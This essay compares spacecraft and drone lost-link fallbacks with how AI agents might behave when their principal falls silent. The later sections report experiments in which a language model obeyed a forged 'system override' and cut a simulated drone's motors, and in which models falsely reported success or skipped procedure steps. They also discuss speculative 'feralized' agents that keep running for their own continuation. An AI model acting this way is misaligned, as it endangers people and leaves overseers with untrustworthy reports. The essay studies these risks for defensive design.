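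A one-in-six chance of failure is also high for a burn that a mission depends on. Rehearsing the simulated scenario would not have removed the fault, but it might have led the team to ask whether the craft should resume by itself.

### A burn that stopped within seconds

NASA's NEAR probe had a similar failure with no planet's gravity to help it. On 20 December 1998 it fired its main engine to match speed with the asteroid Eros, and its software shut the engine down almost at once. A review board found that the engine's normal start-up jolt had exceeded a sideways-acceleration limit that engineers had set too low. A command was missing from the instructions for an aborted burn, and the craft began to tumble. Controllers heard nothing for 27 hours, and the thrusters used 29 kg of propellant before the craft steadied itself.

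NEAR flew past Eros three days later at nearly 1 km/s. Escape velocity from Eros is about 10 m/s, so a partial burn like BepiColombo's would not have been enough to enter orbit. But NEAR had spare propellant and was orbiting the Sun on a path similar to the asteroid's, so controllers could bring it back. It entered orbit around Eros in February 2000, about 13 months later than planned.

The engine was working when NEAR's fault protection stopped it. A tight limit on sideways push is useful during an ordinary burn, since a false alarm only delays the work. During a critical event a false alarm can end the mission, so designers have reason to loosen the limit or lengthen the persistence filter. A real fault would then last longer, but a few seconds of sideways push will usually do less damage than a missed arrival.

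### A separation that cannot stop halfway

ESA's *BepiColombo orbiters to separate on 9–10 December* (2026) describes the plan for the mission's next critical event, the separation of its two orbiters on the night of 9 December. At 21:17 Central European Time, mission control will announce whether the separation can go ahead. If it can, the craft will carry out stored commands on their own and separate about two and a half hours later. The power and data links between them will disconnect, a blade will cut the wires that hold them together, and springs will push them apart.

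Until the links disconnect, stopping mainly causes a delay. After that, stopping partway through the separation could be worse than finishing or never starting. MPO has been supplying Mio's power, and Mio can't use its own solar panels while it is inside its sunshield. If the sequence stopped between the disconnection and the cut, Mio would have neither source. The decision to go ahead therefore has to come before the first step the craft can't easily undo.

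Controllers will also briefly lose contact with MPO after the separation while it adjusts to flying without Mio. They expect three early signs of success: a shift in radio frequency that shows a change in speed, a signal from Mio, and a signal from MPO. ESA will not call the separation a success until data from both craft confirm their positions and condition, and plans to report after 10:00 on 10 December.

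### MAVEN: in safe mode and spinning

BepiColombo's safe mode interrupted a critical event but kept the spacecraft healthy and in contact. Other spacecraft have entered a supposedly safe state and never resumed operations.

MAVEN, a NASA probe, had been studying Mars's upper atmosphere and relaying data from the rovers on the ground since 2014. On 6 December 2025 it passed behind Mars with all its systems working normally, but NASA's antennas found no signal when it should have reappeared. NASA later recovered a fragment of data from receivers that record a whole band of radio frequencies without locking on to a signal. The fragment showed that MAVEN was in safe mode and rotating unusually fast. NASA took the fast rotation as a sign that the craft's path had been disturbed.

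A review board concluded that the rotation had drained the batteries, which cut power to the communications system. NASA announced on 3 June 2026 that the craft was unrecoverable and ended the mission.

A spin can drain a spacecraft's battery even when its solar panels still work. Suppose the panels produce 1,000 W when they face the Sun, and safe mode needs 500 W. If the craft turns end over end, a panel with cells on one side receives sunlight for half of each turn, mostly at an angle, and its average output is $1/\pi$ of the maximum, or 318 W. The battery has to supply the other 182 W, so a 1,500 watt-hour battery lasts about eight hours. These figures are invented, and a different spin axis would give a different answer, but they show how a craft that has switched off everything it can may still run out of power because it failed to hold a steady attitude.

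NASA concluded from one fragment of data and engineering analysis that the rotation led to the loss of radio contact. The cause of the rotation was still unknown in June, and NASA expected the board's final report later in the year. If something else spun the craft first, safe mode was a reasonable response that came too late or was too weak. If the safe-mode response itself caused the spin, as the automatic response probably did on STEREO-B, the fallback destroyed the craft. MAVEN was in safe mode, which is consistent with both explanations.

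### Otter 24C: a fault in the protection

Starfish Space, a company in Washington State, lost its first Otter spacecraft, Otter 24C, in Earth orbit during a $15 million NASA mission to inspect satellites that no longer worked. By 3 November 2026 the company could no longer receive data from it. Boyle (2026), in *Starfish Space loses contact with its Otter spacecraft, ending satellite inspection mission*, attributes the loss to a glitch in the fault protection system.

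Starfish Space, NASA and the satellite company Astro Digital concluded that they could not recover the Otter spacecraft, according to Wall's *Starfish Space loses contact with 1st 'Otter' servicing spacecraft* (2026). Aviation Week's *NASA-Backed Starfish Space Mission Loses Contact With Otter Spacecraft* describes an "unrecoverable communications loss". Starfish and NASA were looking at ways to meet Otter's remaining objectives on other Starfish missions.

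These reports establish that the protection system had a fault and that contact was permanently lost, but not how the first led to the second. The protection system might have switched off the radio, cut its power supply or left the craft pointing the wrong way. Each would require a different fix on the next craft.

If a fault response did switch off the radio, the response also needed a way to turn it back on. Switching off a radio can be right for a while, for example if it is drawing too much current, but the command to restart it can't come over that radio. A command-loss timer could restart it, for example, if the timer runs on separate hardware so that the same fault can't stop both the timer and the radio.

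### Two tests for a fallback

A designer can ask whether the craft can stop what it is doing without harm, which depends on the phase of its mission. BepiColombo could safely enter safe mode after its transfer module separated in September, but not during its braking burn in November. Drones have similar phases, and the MQ-9 that tried to take off after landing in Kuwait was following a procedure that would have been sensible in the air.

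Software can handle this by marking the start and end of each critical event, but the mark needs an expiry time. Suppose the software marks a 37-minute burn as critical at 18:24 and a fault prevents it from clearing the mark. Without an expiry time, the craft might go without its normal protection for weeks. If the mark expires at 19:30, the burn can still finish after a short interruption, and normal protection returns the same evening.

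The designer should also ask whether the craft can still be reached in its fallback state. Morgan lists among JPL's principles that, after any fault, the craft should stay safe and able to receive commands for a set period. This requires the power and steady attitude that safe mode is meant to provide, as well as a working receiver. MAVEN lost power because of its fast rotation, and STEREO-B's transmitter stayed off even when the craft had power.

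A craft can go without contact during a critical event if the silence has a fixed end. BepiColombo turned its antenna away from Earth for its burn and was back in touch the same evening. Controllers could then measure the orbit, look for the software fault and recalculate the remaining burns. The MAVEN and Otter 24C teams could not do this because they could no longer get a correction to their craft.

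## What happens when nobody ever calls back?

A drone that never regains its link can't wait for long, because its battery or fuel runs out. Its designers can influence only where it comes down, for instance through flight termination.

A satellite can wait far longer, because sunlight keeps powering it and a high orbit has almost no air to slow it down. Transit 5B-5, a navigation satellite that the United States launched in December 1964, still orbits the Earth and runs on solar power, though nobody can control it. The command-loss search on JPL's probes also has no built-in end, and MAVEN remained in orbit around Mars after NASA decided to end its mission. If a satellite that has lost contact is to stop transmitting or leave an orbit that others need, somebody has to arrange that while the link still works.

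### The satellite that kept broadcasting

Galaxy 15 relayed television to North America for the satellite company Intelsat. It was in geostationary orbit, 35,786 km above the equator, where a satellite circles the Earth once a day and so appears fixed in the sky. On 5 April 2010 it stopped accepting commands and reporting on its condition.

The rest of the satellite still worked. It kept its antennas pointed at the Earth and its solar panels at the Sun, and it continued to relay television. The Space Review's *Dealing with Galaxy 15* (2010) reports that Intelsat did not at first consider the fault very serious, because customers still had service and a spare satellite, Galaxy 12, could take over.

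But Galaxy 15 needed commands to hold its position. The Earth's gravity is slightly uneven, and it pulls satellites over the Americas towards a point above 105° west. Galaxy 15 started from 133° west and drifted east. Without commands, it would overshoot that point, reach roughly 77° west and then drift back, passing through the stretch of orbit that serves North America.

Satellites there sit about two degrees apart and share the same frequencies, so a ground station uses a narrow beam to reach only its intended satellite. *A Summary of the Galaxy 15 Incident* (Weeden, 2011), a briefing to the UN's space committee, compares the drifting satellite to an open microphone, because it would pick up signals meant for a neighbour and rebroadcast them on top of the neighbour's own transmissions.

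Intelsat sent between 150,000 and 200,000 commands to move the satellite or switch off its transmitters. It then tried a stronger signal, hoping to overload the power system and shut the satellite down. Neither worked, so operators of neighbouring satellites had to work around it.

A dish's beam is about $70\lambda/D$ degrees wide, where $\lambda$ is the wavelength and $D$ is the dish's diameter. Signals sent up to these satellites have a wavelength of about 5 cm, so a 4.5 m dish has a beam 0.78° wide and a 19 m dish has one 0.18° wide. If Galaxy 15 were 0.4° from its neighbour, it would receive about half as much power as the neighbour from a 4.5 m dish aimed at the neighbour, but only a trace from a 19 m dish. Operators therefore rerouted traffic through large antennas, especially Intelsat's 19 m dish in Maryland. According to SpaceNews, Galaxy 15 came within 0.4° of another satellite twice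 during 15 fly-bys.

The fly-bys went well. Intelsat put the cost at under $1 million, and the worst reported interference was a brief interruption to US weather data on 6 December. However, they required eight months of cooperation between competitors and thousands of hours of work by Intelsat's staff.

Galaxy 15's own work also suffered. It carried a second payload that helped aircraft navigate by satellite, and halfway through the drift it was too far east for the FAA to provide that service over Alaska. A satellite should keep working only while it is in the right place, and Galaxy 15 could not stay there without its controllers.

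### A power failure that helped

Intelsat expected Galaxy 15 to shut down by itself within months. Sunlight pushes unevenly on a satellite, and the reaction wheels absorb the push by spinning faster. Once they reached their maximum speed, the satellite would turn away from the Sun and its battery would run down. In TV Technology's *The Galaxy 15 saga continues*, Intelsat relays the maker's forecast that the satellite would then swing back into sunlight, and that the returning power might restart its command system.

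The forecast was right except for the date. Intelsat had hoped for August, but time in the Earth's shadow slowed the satellite's loss of attitude control, according to Physics Today's *Runaway satellite poses threat to other satellites’ broadcasting ability* (2010). Galaxy 15 lost its lock on the Earth on 17 December, and most of its payload shut down. On 23 December the battery went flat and the command unit reset. The satellite soon accepted commands again, and Intelsat put it in safe mode.

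Galaxy 15 recovered because it lost power, the same thing that ended MAVEN's mission. *Build-up of static electricity turned satellite into zombie* (Clark, 2011) explains that investigators concluded static electricity had upset the satellite's software. They ruled out a solar flare, which early accounts had suspected. Since a restart cleared the fault, a timer that rebooted the command unit after a few silent days would probably have ended the episode in April. But STEREO-B carried such a timer, and the reset set off the events that destroyed the spacecraft.

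### A timer for the transmitter

Intelsat loaded new software onto Galaxy 15 and its sister satellites so that the communications payload would switch off after 21 days without specific commands from the ground. This was a milder remedy than a general reset.

In 2010 this would have silenced Galaxy 15 on 26 April, four weeks before it reached the slot of its first neighbour, AMC-11. The satellite took 48 days to get there. If it accelerated steadily, the distance grew with the square of the time, so after 21 days it had gone only about a fifth of the way. An operator therefore has time within the three weeks to fix a fault on the ground or move its customers before the drift affects other operators.

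The timer was needed in August 2022, when Galaxy 15 stopped responding on the 10th, came back on the 14th and was lost again on the 15th. Intelsat told its regulator that the payload would shut off on 31 August unless a command got through, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Intelsat loses control of broadcast satellite after geomagnetic storm* (2022). That is 21 days after the first failure, so the brief recovery apparently did not restart the countdown. Perhaps the controllers had no chance to send the specific commands needed to restart it.

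The payload went off on the day. SpaceNews (2022) reports that Intelsat had moved every customer to another satellite by then.

| | 2010 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| First loss of control | 5 April | 10 August |
| Payload switched off | 17 December | 31 August |
| Time between the two | 256 days | 21 days |
| What switched it off | Loss of power | Timer |

The timer did not stop Galaxy 15 from drifting, and it was about to pass through its neighbours' slots again. Their operators now had to worry only about a physical collision, which is easier to avoid because the slots are so far apart.

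### The duty to fall silent

In 2010, the international Radio Regulations, reproduced in ITU's *Space services*, already required satellites to carry devices that let controllers stop their transmissions immediately by command. The ITU had reminded operators of the rule in a 2003 circular because designers of some satellites had not systematically included the equipment.

Galaxy 15 could be switched off only by command, and the satellite had stopped accepting commands. The racing drone's kill switch at Goodwood had failed in much the same way.

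There are two ways around this. One is to make the switch-off system independent of all other systems, as guidance from the IARU (2019), the federation of amateur radio societies, some of which fly their own small satellites, recommends. The other is for the satellite to fall silent without a command. The United States long allowed for that: *Cessation of emissions* (2020), from the FCC, the federal radio regulator, lists battery life and timers alongside ground command as acceptable ways to ensure that transmissions end. A satellite whose battery wears out eventually meets that wording, but Galaxy 15 shows that this can take a long time.

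### Clearing the orbit

A silent satellite can still hit something. It can also explode years after its mission ends because of leftover propellant, pressurized gas or charged batteries, so operators are supposed to vent the tanks and discharge the batteries, which engineers call passivation. They are also supposed to move the satellite out of the way.

Moving a vehicle to a disposal orbit is not enough, because it can still break up there. A rocket stage that launched an American weather satellite in March 2018 went to a disposal orbit as planned. It broke up six and a half years later, according to NASA (2025), and other stages had broken up in similar orbits before it.

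Satellites in low orbits can drop into the atmosphere and burn up. In 2022 the FCC cut the time operators have to bring them down from 25 years after the end of the mission to five, as Boing Boing's *FCC satellites in low earth orbit must fall after 5 years* (2022) reported. The limit covers orbits below 2,000 km.

Bringing down a geostationary satellite would take far too much propellant, so operators push it up into a "graveyard" orbit. Space agencies have agreed a formula for the minimum rise in kilometres:

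$$\Delta H = 235 + 1000\, C_R \frac{A}{m}$$

Here $A$ is the satellite's area in square metres facing the Sun, $m$ is its mass in kilograms, and $C_R$ is a number between one and two that depends on how much light the satellite reflects. The second term accounts for sunlight, which gradually makes the orbit of a large, light object more oval and brings its lowest point back down. A 2,000 kg satellite with an area of 40 m² and a $C_R$ of 1.5 has to climb at least 265 km.

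A 300 km climb changes the satellite's speed by only about 11 m/s, which uses roughly as much propellant as two or three months of holding its position. But the operator has to reserve that propellant while the satellite still has customers, giving up months in which it could earn money. According to the Space Review, only 11 of the 21 geostationary satellites that reached the end of their lives in 2009 were disposed of properly. In 2023, 25 of 29 went to a graveyard orbit, according to TalkSatellite.

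Regulators mostly apply pressure before launch, when an operator still needs their approval. The FCC adopted new satellite rules, Part 100, on 22 July 2026. Under these rules, an operator may get a conditional licence before its disposal plan is finished, but may not launch until the FCC has approved the plan (Holland & Knight, 2026). The existing debris rules were to stay in place, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Set to Consider Rewrite of Satellite Licensing Rules* (2026). In 2020 the FCC also asked for views on a bond that operators would get back only after a successful disposal (Federal Register, 2020), which would keep some pressure on them after launch.

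A disposal plan works only if the operator can still command the satellite when it's time to carry the plan out. The FCC's rule on draining stored energy excused operators who couldn't do it because of a technical failure beyond their control. It's hard to see what else a regulator could write, since nobody can drain a tank on a satellite that doesn't respond to commands. But operators can control how long they wait before disposing of a satellite. Galaxy 15's licence was due to expire in February 2021. Intelsat (2021) asked to extend it to December 2023 because the satellite had service life left, and assured the FCC that this would not affect the disposal plan. Eighteen months later, the company could not command the satellite.

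By July 2024, Galaxy 15's lowest point was about 323 km above geostationary height, based on the orbit listed on the satellite-tracking page *GALAXY 15*. Natural forces don't lift a whole orbit that far, so Intelsat must have regained control for long enough to fire the thrusters.

### Should a silent satellite dispose of itself?

Intelsat's timer could in principle go further, silencing the payload after 21 days and then, after perhaps a year, raising the satellite's orbit and emptying its tanks. It isn't clear that any constellation has anything like this, and there are good reasons to hesitate before adding it.

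Passivation can't be undone. Galaxy 15 was out of contact for nearly nine months in 2010 and then worked for more than eleven years. If its software had vented the propellant after six months, Intelsat would have lost those years of service. Switching off a transmitter does little harm by comparison, because a later command can switch it on again, so it makes sense to switch off the transmitter early and passivate very late.

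An unsupervised engine burn is also risky. Many small satellites have weak electric thrusters, so they take months to change orbit and cross the paths of other satellites on the way down. Controllers normally steer around those satellites, but they can't send a collision warning to a satellite that can't receive their signals.

The worst case is a false alarm that affects every satellite at once. If a single control centre ran 600 satellites and a cyberattack or bankruptcy closed it for longer than the timer allows, all 600 would begin to leave orbit, even though they still worked perfectly.

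A satellite in a low enough orbit will come down even if nobody can reach it. SpaceX keeps its Starlink satellites below about 600 km, where drag from the thin air brings a dead one down within roughly five years without any software or propellant. OneWeb's satellites fly at 1,200 km, where a dead one will stay up for centuries. OneWeb has fitted them with a fixture that a removal craft could grab, but that craft would need a working link.

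### The spacecraft that outlasted its controllers

ISEE-3 had the opposite problem from Galaxy 15. NASA launched it in 1978 to study the solar wind, sent it through the tail of a comet, and stopped operating it in 1997, though the spacecraft was healthy and its transmitter was still on. Its steady spin kept its orientation stable, so it could coast around the Sun for years without anyone controlling it. NASA's antennas picked up its signal in 2008, but the agency had already removed the ground equipment needed to command it and did not want to pay for new equipment.

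ISEE-3's orbit would bring it back past the Earth in August 2014. Volunteers led by engineer Dennis Wingo and space journalist Keith Cowing wanted to fire its engines and return it to its original station between the Earth and the Sun. They raised about $160,000 from the public. In May 2014 NASA signed an agreement that let them try, the first it had made for a spacecraft it no longer intended to use.

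Getting permission was perhaps easier than the technical work. The volunteers had to find old manuals, consult retired engineers and imitate the missing equipment in software. On 29 May they made contact through the Arecibo dish in Puerto Rico, and on 2 July they fired the thrusters to adjust the spin. A longer burn six days later failed, probably because the gas that pushed the propellant through the pipes had run out. ISEE-3 passed the Moon in August on its old course, and the volunteers lost contact in September.

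If NASA had followed modern practice in 1997 by switching off the transmitter and draining the tanks, ISEE-3 could not have been revived. Leaving the signal on did no harm in deep space, where there were no other spacecraft nearby to disturb, but it would have been irresponsible in geostationary orbit.

### Who may take over?

Someone who rescues an abandoned ship at sea can claim a reward, but space law has no equivalent. Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, the state that registered a spacecraft keeps jurisdiction over it, and the owner still owns it after leaving it in orbit. So the volunteers needed NASA's agreement, however long the spacecraft had been silent.

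ISEE-3 could not check that they had it. Its designers relied on few people having a large enough transmitter and knowing the command format. Anyone else with the same manuals and a transmitter as powerful as Arecibo's could have fired the thrusters.

A newer craft can require each command to carry a code that only the holder of a secret key can compute. This keeps strangers out, but a valid code shows only that the sender has the key. The craft would accept commands from a former employee who kept a copy and reject those from a rightful successor who never received one. If NASA had protected ISEE-3 this way and lost the key in the 17 years after its last command, the volunteers could not have commanded the craft even with NASA's agreement.

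A designer could let the craft accept a new key after a long enough silence. But an opponent can create silence by jamming, as with a drone, and then pose as the new owner. A wait of several years would make that very hard, but it would also lock out a rightful successor for just as long.

It is safer to settle the matter while the old controllers are still there. They can deposit a copy of the key with a regulator, or use their last command to name the next key holder. That works for a planned sale or the end of a mission, provided somebody expects a successor. In 1997 NASA had no reason to expect that anyone would want ISEE-3 back.

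## Does the comparison with AI agents hold?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses a series of steps and carries them out through other software, for example by searching the web, editing files, sending emails or spending money. Kolt (2026) writes in *Governing AI Agents* that such systems can plan and execute complex tasks with limited human involvement. An agent's principal is the person or organization that authorizes it and on whose behalf it acts. If a shop uses an agent to reorder stock, the shop is the principal.

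An agent may lose contact with its principal for a few hours, because a messaging service is down or the person is on a flight, or it may lose its principal for good. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026), a speculative paper on what agents might do in the second case, covers principals who die, lose the keys that control the agent, or belong to an online organization that dissolves because its members stop taking part. It points out that the tools proposed for governing agents, such as identifiers and liability rules, are designed for a principal who still exists and can be found.

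The comparison holds in at least one respect. If an agent asks whether it may pay an invoice and gets no answer, it can't tell whether the person who should answer is asleep or dead, just as a drone that loses its signal can't tell whether a hill is in the way or its receiver is broken.

### The argument, premise by premise

The case for giving an agent a lost-link procedure runs like this:

1. An agent, like a craft, acts on authority that somebody else gave it.
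2. That authority, and the information behind it, go out of date while the principal is silent.
3. Other people can plan around the agent's behavior if they know it in advance.
4. So designers should decide beforehand what the agent does when its principal falls silent.

Few people would dispute the first premise. Kolt uses the law of agency, which governs people who act for others, to analyze AI agents, and *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) holds that an agent's behavior has to stay connected to the mandate its principal gave it. But an air traffic clearance specifies a route, an altitude and a limit, while an instruction like "Sort out my insurance" has no comparable detail. An agent whose principal goes silent may therefore have to guess what its mandate covers as well as whether it still applies.

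Outdated authority is a familiar problem in computer security. A program checks a permission, the permission changes, and the program acts on the old one. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems* applies this to agents. Suppose a manager authorizes an agent on Monday to spend $20,000 on parts, the firm cancels the project on Wednesday, and the agent places the order on Thursday. The foundation adds that a person who loses authority partway through a task stops, while an agent with nobody to refer the matter to does not. This slightly overstates the difference, since a purchasing clerk who hadn't heard about the cancellation would also place the order.

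Information can also go stale when the link is fine. Hicks and Collins compare agents with spacecraft directly in *What Deep Space Operations Can Teach Us About Agentic AI*. Hicks has a commercial interest in the subject because he works for Cisco ThousandEyes, which sells network monitoring. His example is a driverless mining truck that updates its copy of the blasting schedule at set times. If managers change the schedule just after an update, the truck keeps driving by the old one, and no timeout expires because the connection is healthy. He concludes that designers have to monitor the connection and the age of the data separately. He also says that deep-space engineers have not fully solved the problem.

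The third premise is weaker for agents than for aircraft. Air traffic controllers move other traffic out of a silent aircraft's way, and nobody does this for an agent that is reconciling accounts. Still, knowing what the agent will do would help a supplier waiting for payment, and a principal who returns after a week and has to find out what happened. Predictability also helps attackers, as it does when an opponent can jam a drone. If an agent approves refunds after 24 hours without an answer, a fraudster can get one approved by keeping the supervisor's inbox full for a day.

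Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion also requires that a decision made beforehand be better than one made on the spot. This is easy to accept for a drone, which can judge very little, but an agent may be able to read its principal's calendar, see that they are on a six-hour flight, and wait. The closest comparison in aviation is therefore a pilot whose radio has failed, who can still think but follows the published rule except in an emergency. Whether an agent should have the same freedom to depart from its procedure depends on how good its judgment is and whether anyone can check that in advance.

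### Which link has broken?

A drone that loses its link usually loses its only connection to people. An agent has several connections, and each can fail while the others work:

| Broken connection | What the agent can still do | Closest case among craft |
|---|---|---|
| Principal to agent | Everything except ask questions and receive orders | Pilot whose radio has failed |
| Agent's program to its language model | Nothing new, though jobs it has started may run on | Jet on autopilot after the pilot passes out |
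| Agent's program to one of its tools | Plan and ask, but not see whether its last action worked | Controllers who have lost the downlink |

The last case can be expensive. If an agent sends a supplier a payment and the connection drops before the bank confirms it, sending it again may pay the supplier twice.

An experiment with simulated drones shows why the broken connection matters. *An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness* (Ramos Silva and Burke, 2026) describes a server that lets language models command drones. A client program passes a request to the model and sends the model's commands to the server, which checks each one and forwards it to the drone's autopilot over MAVLink.

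In one test, the client started a survey of 25 waypoints with a single command, and the server loaded the whole flight plan onto the autopilot. The researchers then destroyed the client in mid-flight, leaving nothing connected to the server for 243 seconds. The drone reached four more items in that time, and the mission was 96% done when a new client connected. In all, the drone reached 27 of the 28 items in its plan and completed the remaining one, the return and landing.

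The connection that failed here was between the client and the server. The server could still monitor the drone, and would have sent it home at 25% battery or if it crossed its boundary. Ramos Silva and Burke rely on the autopilot's fallback if the link between the server and the drone breaks, but this flight did not test that fallback. The drone didn't need a language model to keep flying, because the plan was already on the autopilot. An earlier 37.8-minute flight also continued through a four-minute client absence, and its client was a fixed script with no model.

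The experiment is good evidence for storing the plan below the part of the chain that may disappear, but it provides little evidence about how a language model behaves when its principal disappears. When language models supervised the same kind of long mission without losing contact, six of nine attempts failed.

### An agent may have nothing that ends its wait

A drone's fallback procedure has to end when its battery runs out. An agent on a rented server can run for as long as somebody pays the bill, which can be years if they forget about a direct debit. That makes it more like Galaxy 15, the satellite that kept broadcasting after it stopped accepting commands. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* describes a worse case, in which the agent's original objective gradually stops describing what it does and only the behavior that keeps it running survives. The paper calls such agents "feralized". This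 scenario is speculative, but it doesn't require the agent to be malicious.

Designers can answer this objection by giving agents a substitute for the missing battery, such as a spending cap or passwords that expire. Intelsat did much the same when it gave Galaxy 15 a 21-day timer. Agents also have an advantage over drones, because they can save their work, shut down for a month and resume where they stopped.

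The danger comes from what an agent does if it keeps trying. Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, sorts the result of each attempt into four kinds: the agent completes the task as approved, stops safely, goes outside its permitted scope, or continues to another attempt. In the simplest version of such a model, the chances stay the same every time. If they are $c$ for completing, $s$ for stopping and $e$ for going out of scope, the chance that the agent goes out of scope within $n$ attempts is

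$$\frac{e}{c+s+e}\left(1-(1-c-s-e)^n\right)$$

Limiting an agent's attempts makes it less likely to go out of scope, and so does making it readier to stop. Suppose $c$ is 3%, $s$ is 5% and $e$ is 2%. The agent then goes out of scope about 5% of the time if it is limited to three attempts, 13% if it is limited to ten, and 20% if it has no limit. If the designers raise $s$, the chance of stopping safely on each attempt, from 5% to 25%, the figure with no limit falls to 7%.

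Developers rarely test for the second of these. Bouke audited 102 safety evaluations of agents and found that only 26 treated safe stopping as a separate outcome. In 79 of the 102, an agent that ran out of attempts or budget simply counted as a failure. Training an agent to score well on such a test would teach it not to stop.

### Silence is often normal

Somebody who gives an agent an eight-hour task expects to hear nothing from it until the evening, and the agent should expect the same silence from them. People don't send regular signals to show they are still there, so an agent that treated four hours of silence as a lost link would do so every night. A timeout of 64 hours would cover an ordinary weekend, from Friday at 5 pm to Monday at 9 am, but if the principal died on a Monday morning, the agent would not react until early Thursday.

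Space probes have the same difficulty, so their controllers lengthen the command-loss timer before a planned silence. A designer can also start an agent's timeout only when the agent asks a question that needs an answer, so that ordinary silence never counts. The principal would then have to say roughly how soon they normally reply.

But the language model can't run the timer. In 110 simulated flights, Ramos Silva and Burke asked models to hold a drone steady for about ten seconds. The holds lasted from 1.1 to 26.7 seconds, and only 26 came within two seconds of the target. The models had no clock, so they could let time pass only by sending another command or request. Some wrote that they would wait ten seconds and ordered the landing in the same message. Ordinary code can count the hours exactly and alert the model when they run out.

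### Somebody else to ask, or to obey

Unlike a drone that has lost its link, an agent with an email account can still contact other people, such as its principal's assistant, spouse or employer. This looks like an improvement, and aviation rules similarly encourage a pilot with a failed radio to try a relay through another aircraft.

The relay also shows how far a colleague's role should go. A crew that relays a message passes on what the air traffic controller said and does not issue its own clearance. An agent that writes to a colleague may get back "just go ahead", which could be the principal's decision or only the colleague's opinion. If the agent accepts it as an order, it has in effect taken on a new principal that the original one never chose.

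An agent may also try to work out what the principal would have said. A principal who has approved 40 similar invoices would probably approve the next one. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* warns against silently replacing the priorities a user authorized with patterns the agent has learned when the two conflict. The next invoice may well be fine, but a missing reply can mean that something has changed in the principal's life, and that is when the pattern is most likely to have broken.

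It is best to let the agent seek contact freely but seek authority only where the principal has allowed it. The principal can name a deputy and state what the deputy may decide. This works badly when the principal never expected to need a deputy, as happened when NASA stopped operating ISEE-3. The agent then has nobody to obey and should do very little.

### Strangers can reach it too

An outsider needs a transmitter and usually a key to command a drone, but an agent that reads email and web pages takes in text from anyone. While the principal isn't answering, someone claiming to be the principal's new manager may message the agent, and the agent can't check the claim with the principal.

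Ramos Silva and Burke sent models controlling a simulated drone a message headed as a system override. The message claimed to cancel earlier safety instructions, supplied an authorization code, and ordered the model to cut the drone's motors, climb to 5,000 m and erase the flight logs. In the main set of trials, ten of the eleven model configurations never carried out a destructive command. The exception, Grok 4.20 with reasoning turned off, cut the motors in all ten of its trials. With reasoning turned on, the same model refused every time.

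The server's defenses had mixed results. It rejected every forged code. For dangerous commands, it also sent the model a warning and a token, and the model had to repeat the command with the token to confirm it. In other sets of trials, some models that had accepted the false orders did this and cut the motors. The 5,000 m climb failed in every case because the server refused any altitude above its limit, regardless of who asked or why.

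Code should therefore verify identity, using keys that strangers don't have, and some limits should apply even to commands that seem genuine. But an agent can't block every message that lacks a valid key, because it has to read strangers' messages to do its job, and it may act on text that it should only read.

### A language model may not follow the script

Unlike an autopilot, which runs the same code every time, a language model can read a procedure, appear to accept it and then do something else. *AeroCopilotBench* (2026) tested models on aircraft emergency procedures in a simulated cockpit. Its researchers chose four models for closer study because their results spanned the range, and these succeeded in 12%, 28%, 46% and 59% of episodes.

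The researchers reviewed all 557 of those four models' failures. Some models left out a required step entirely. Others listed a step but never carried it out, or reported at the end that they had done something they had not. In one episode, a model that had to restore electrical power left the standby battery off because it reasoned that switching it off had been part of the earlier procedure for an electrical fire. This mistake is worrying for a lost-link procedure because the model's reason sounded good and nobody was there to question it.

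The strongest reply is to have separate code run the script instead of the model. That code can hold the timer, withdraw the agent's passwords and stop it from starting new work, whatever the model does. Ramos Silva and Burke took this approach with a geofence, a boundary that the server enforces. In 110 simulated trials, they ordered models to fly a drone 50 km north, far beyond the boundary. The models declined in 48 trials and tried in 62, and the server blocked all 62 attempts. The researchers wrote both the server and the tests, and they acknowledge that an outside attacker might find a case they had not thought of.

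Separate code can fail, as BepiColombo's interrupted burn and the loss of Otter 24C show. Its more common limitation is that it can take only crude actions, such as blocking a payment. It can't close a half-finished negotiation politely or decide which of two customers to warn first. The more a fallback needs such judgment, the more it has to rely on the model, and the less certain it is to happen as written.

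The code should also handle reporting. Ramos Silva and Burke counted 123 failed trials under their main scoring rule. In 62 of them the model told the operator that it had succeeded, though in 30 of those it was repeating a false message from the researchers' own server. A principal who returns after a long absence would do better to start with a log that the model cannot write to than with the model's own report.

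*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) looked at how other safety-critical fields, including air combat, define loss of control, and found the definitions too varied to be of much use for AI. It adds that those fields have not had to account for a system that might itself drive the loss. Unlike a drone, which does not jam its own radio, an agent that gained freedom whenever its principal fell silent could, at least in principle, come to favor behavior that kept the principal out of touch. Designers can remove this particular incentive by making sure that losing contact never gives an agent permission to do more.

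### What happened when many cars stopped at once

A fallback that works for one agent may fail when a thousand use it. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, ran into this problem in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a power cut hit nearly a third of the city and knocked out traffic lights.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes a car first asks remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go, and waits for their answer. Waymo adopted these checks out of caution in its early days, and they worked in smaller outages. In a larger outage, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, and the requests piled up.

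Waymo (2026) reported to California's regulator that 829 of its cars were in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. The first signals failed around noon and caused no notable trouble for hours. At about 5 pm requests rose well above normal, and at about 5:55 pm Waymo suspended its service. Its cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which they needed outside help to proceed. Some of the stops had other causes, such as heavy traffic. More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself.

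The city's account is less reassuring. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Most came after 6 pm, when Waymo had already suspended the service. A stopped Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one call lasted 53 minutes, mostly on hold. The city warns that its records were never meant to measure the effect of driverless cars and probably miss many incidents.

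It isn't clear that the cars had lost their link. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the outage also knocked out cellular networks, and describes the danger as cars losing contact with their remote staff. Waymo blames the backlog of requests. If that is right, the radio connection mostly worked, but the remote staff received more requests than they could answer. A waiting car can't distinguish a lost connection from a backlog. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that he saw an "operational management failure" and no apparent fault in the cars' software.

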